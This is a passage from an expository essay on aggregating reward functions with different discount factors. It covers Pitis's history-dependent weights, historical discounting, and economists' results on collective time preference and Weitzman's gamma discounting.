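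In the earlier example where the owner wanted one room vacuumed and the other mopped, the goal itself depended on history. Here both goals have Markov rewards, and the dependence on history appears only when we combine them. Pitis argues that his result pushes Sutton's reward hypothesis to its limits, to the extent that general tasks consist of several objectives.

### Weights that change with time

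Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. The designer first picks a combined discount factor γ, say 0.9. The state then gets one extra number for each goal, $y_i$, which starts at that goal's weight. After every action, the agent updates it:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}$$

The combined reward at each step is the sum of the goals' rewards, each multiplied by its current $y_i$. In the example, the $y_i$ for work stays at 1, because 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the $y_i$ for play is multiplied by 5/9 at each step.

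| Step | Weight on play | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.154 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 0.3 |

The agent now plays once and works from then on, and it doesn't change its mind. The total is 3.20, as planned.

The original example has only one state, yet playing earns 0.5 at one step and 0.278 at the next. The reward is therefore non-Markovian in the original state, but it becomes Markovian once the state includes the weights. Storing one number per goal also takes far less memory than recording the whole history. If the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on the time step, so the state could include the time step instead.

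The theorem doesn't determine γ. Pitis suggests using the highest of the goals' discount factors, or rescaling the weights to add up to 1 at each step, but treats the choice as an open normative question. The choice doesn't affect which plan is best from a given point, because each update divides the weights by the same γ that discounts the rewards.

A more serious problem is that the agent must always follow the compromise set at the first step. After ten steps, the weight on play has fallen to 0.0028. If an exceptional game worth 50 points of play then comes up, it counts as only 0.14, and the agent keeps working for 0.3. Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency lets the preferences at the first step control all later choices, and offers two compromises.

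Under *N-step commitment*, the agent resets the weights to their starting values every N steps, so it plays once every N steps and works in between. Even the first planner loses little. Playing once and then working for 30 steps is worth 3.09 at the start, whatever happens later, compared with 3.00 for always working. But the agent breaks its earlier plan at every reset, and if N is 1, it procrastinates just as the original agent did.

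*Historical discounting* makes the change gradual. The designer picks a number η between 0 and 1, and each update mixes the old weight with the weight that the goal would get from a fresh start, $w_i$:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Setting η = 1 gives the original repair, while setting η = 0 makes the agent decide afresh at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the example plays once and then always works if η is above 0.9, but never stops playing if η is 0.6 or less. At η = 0.98, the weight on play levels off at about 0.04, so the exceptional game at step ten counts as 2.3 points and the agent plays it.

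Pitis also tests historical discounting on an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing constant play and starts to value playing once every ten steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
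| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first planner loses almost nothing, and the agent still adopts its new tastes eventually. This compromise is attractive, but it is not fully dynamically consistent, and no axiom determines which η the designer should use.

### What economists found about groups

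Economists had already met the same conflict in groups of people. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who share everything they consume and maximise the sum of their discounted utilities. Given a choice between 10 units of utility today and 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because it is worth 20 to them jointly and the 15 is worth 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

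Other ways of combining preferences, besides adding utilities, can cause the same problem. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's ranking is time consistent, by their definition, and respects unanimous preferences, it must use the discount factor of one of the group's members. If all the members have different discount factors, that member is a dictator.

An example shows why a compromise discount factor fails. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 are considering three plans that affect their shared rewards over three steps. Plan A changes nothing, plan B changes the rewards by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C by +2, −6 and +3.

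| Discount factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the group contained only the people with factors of 0 and 1, both would prefer B to A, but the group would choose A if it used their average factor of 0.5.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. When all three people vote, B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. The group's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

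*The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) reaches a related result for groups in which, as Jackson and Yariv point out, each person can have their own stream of consumption. A group ranking that respects its members' preferences can ignore the past and remain time consistent only if each person's utility is additive and the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For the ranking to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

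All three impossibility results assume that the combined ranking respects agreement among the individuals and doesn't depend on the date or on past events. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the second assumption causes the impossibility. Jackson and Yariv's "time consistency" is actually stationarity combined with time invariance, which means resetting the clock each day. A group that doesn't reset its clock can keep to its plans without a dictator. To do so, it must make each person's weight at date τ proportional to their starting weight times $\gamma_i^{\tau}$, which is Pitis's repair for constant discount factors.

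This also changes how we should read an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which people chose on behalf of groups whose discount factors the experimenters had fixed. Tokens of different colours stood for different dates. Three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the same way as Constantine and Patience, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the experimenters' definition. But they chose only between fixed streams and never returned to a plan after part of it had happened. Millner and Heal therefore conclude, convincingly, that the experiment tested stationarity and provides little evidence about whether people would keep to a plan.

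### Averaging discount rates

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. He found that even if each of them believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the effective social rate fall significantly over time.

The reason is that he averages discount factors, not rates. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, gives the effective rate for a delay of t years as

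$$R(t) = -\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\sum_i w_i e^{-r_i t}\Big)$$

where $r_i$ are the individual rates and $w_i$ their weights, which add up to 1. This rate starts at the average of the individual rates and falls towards the lowest. With equal weights on rates of 1% and 7%, it is about 4% for a delay of one year, 3.6% for ten years, 1.7% for 100 and 1.1% for 500. The higher rate shrinks its own contribution to the average until almost nothing of it is left. A benefit 100 years away gets a weight of 0.18, ten times as much as at a constant 4%.

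The same arithmetic can produce hyperbolic discounting. Jackson and Yariv show that if people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding up their utilities gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

Like the sum that Constantine and Patience maximise, Weitzman's rule assumes fixed weights and constant individual rates, so it can lead to the same reversals. With rates of 1% and 7%, today's plan discounts year 101 relative to year 100 at about 1%, but a group that averages afresh in year 100 will use about 4%. If the rates represent uncertainty about a single true rate, later evidence may show which is right, and revising the plan is then just learning. If they represent disagreement between patient and impatient people, that disagreement may never go away.

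Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, raises a different objection to Weitzman's rule, which governments in the UK, France and Norway use to evaluate long-term policies. He finds no social preference within the usual discounted-expected-utility framework that generally supports the rule.

Recent work in economics still treats the conflict as unavoidable unless some condition is relaxed. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies a planner who sets a company's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates, and notes that the planner becomes time-inconsistent even when simply averaging their valuations. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) mentions a solution by Feng and Ke, who keep consistency by changing the Pareto condition.

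### Should an old compromise bind the agent?

Dynamic consistency is the easiest of the axioms to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes inconsistency as puzzling mainly when an agent has lasting concerns and its choices serve them badly. If the agent has changed so much that no such concerns remain, inconsistency may be inevitable. The procrastinator's inconsistency is puzzling because the agent has the same two goals throughout, and its choices serve them badly as a pair.

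Millner and Heal give an example in which consistency also seems fair. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the weights treats the sisters as having equal claims, and so takes some of Bertha's savings for Ada. A planner who keeps to the original compromise leaves Bertha's savings alone.

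In their other example, a nation finds oil and decides in each period how much to extract. The voters change over time, and each new group will probably weigh its own members' opinions without considering what earlier voters wanted. Millner and Heal offer this as a description of how nations behave, not as an ideal.

A robot that serves the same couple for years is more like the twins' planner. If Alice got her way early on because she was impatient, Bob can fairly expect more influence later. But if the couple sell the robot, the new owners have no reason to accept weights that depend on how long someone else owned it. A designer could then reset the weights at the sale, which is easier to justify than resetting them every N steps.

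### Could everyone use the same discount factor?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all individuals use the same probabilities. Pitis asks, but does not answer, whether there might likewise be an objective time preference that the designer could impose on every goal, which would remove the impossibility.

Part of a discount factor can be objective. If Alice and Bob discount only because the robot may break down, they should agree on the factor once they agree on the breakdown rate. But if Alice cares less about next year than Bob does, no fact about the robot will resolve their disagreement.

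Imposing a common discount factor also changes how much each goal counts. In the work-and-play example, play earns more per step than work, so the agent always plays, whatever the common factor. At a factor of 0.9, always playing is worth 5 points, but it was worth only 1 under the original play goal. The designer could bring that value back to 1 by cutting the reward for play to 0.1, but then the agent would always work, so neither reward makes it play once and then work.

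*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes that an agent learn the best policies for many values of the discount factor γ at once, so that users can see how each policy behaves before choosing one. This would help an owner who doesn't know what γ = 0.99 implies. It doesn't reconcile two owners with different time preferences, since each policy is still learned by applying one discount factor to all the rewards.

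### Does average reward escape?

If the designer averages the points from both goals over time, there are no discount factors to conflict. The agent then always plays, because 0.5 points per step is more than 0.3.

Pitis considers a version that keeps each goal's own discount factor and scores a policy by averaging its discounted values over the states it visits in the long run. With a single goal, γ doesn't affect how this score ranks policies, but with two goals, each goal's γ sets a fixed weight on its average reward. The average reward from play is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the average reward from work by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Always working therefore scores 3 and always playing scores 1, so the agent works without putting it off.

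But under this score, always working ties with playing once and then always working, because one step makes no difference in the long run. Pitis objects that the agent clearly should play once. Playing once raises the value at the first step from 3 to 3.2 and leaves the value at every later step unchanged.

Averaging violates Pareto indifference too. Suppose a special game earns 1 point of play immediately but rules out all play and work afterwards. At γ = 0.5, the game is worth as much as ordinary play forever under the play goal, and both are worth nothing under the work goal. Pareto indifference therefore requires ranking them equally, but either way of averaging ranks ordinary play forever higher.
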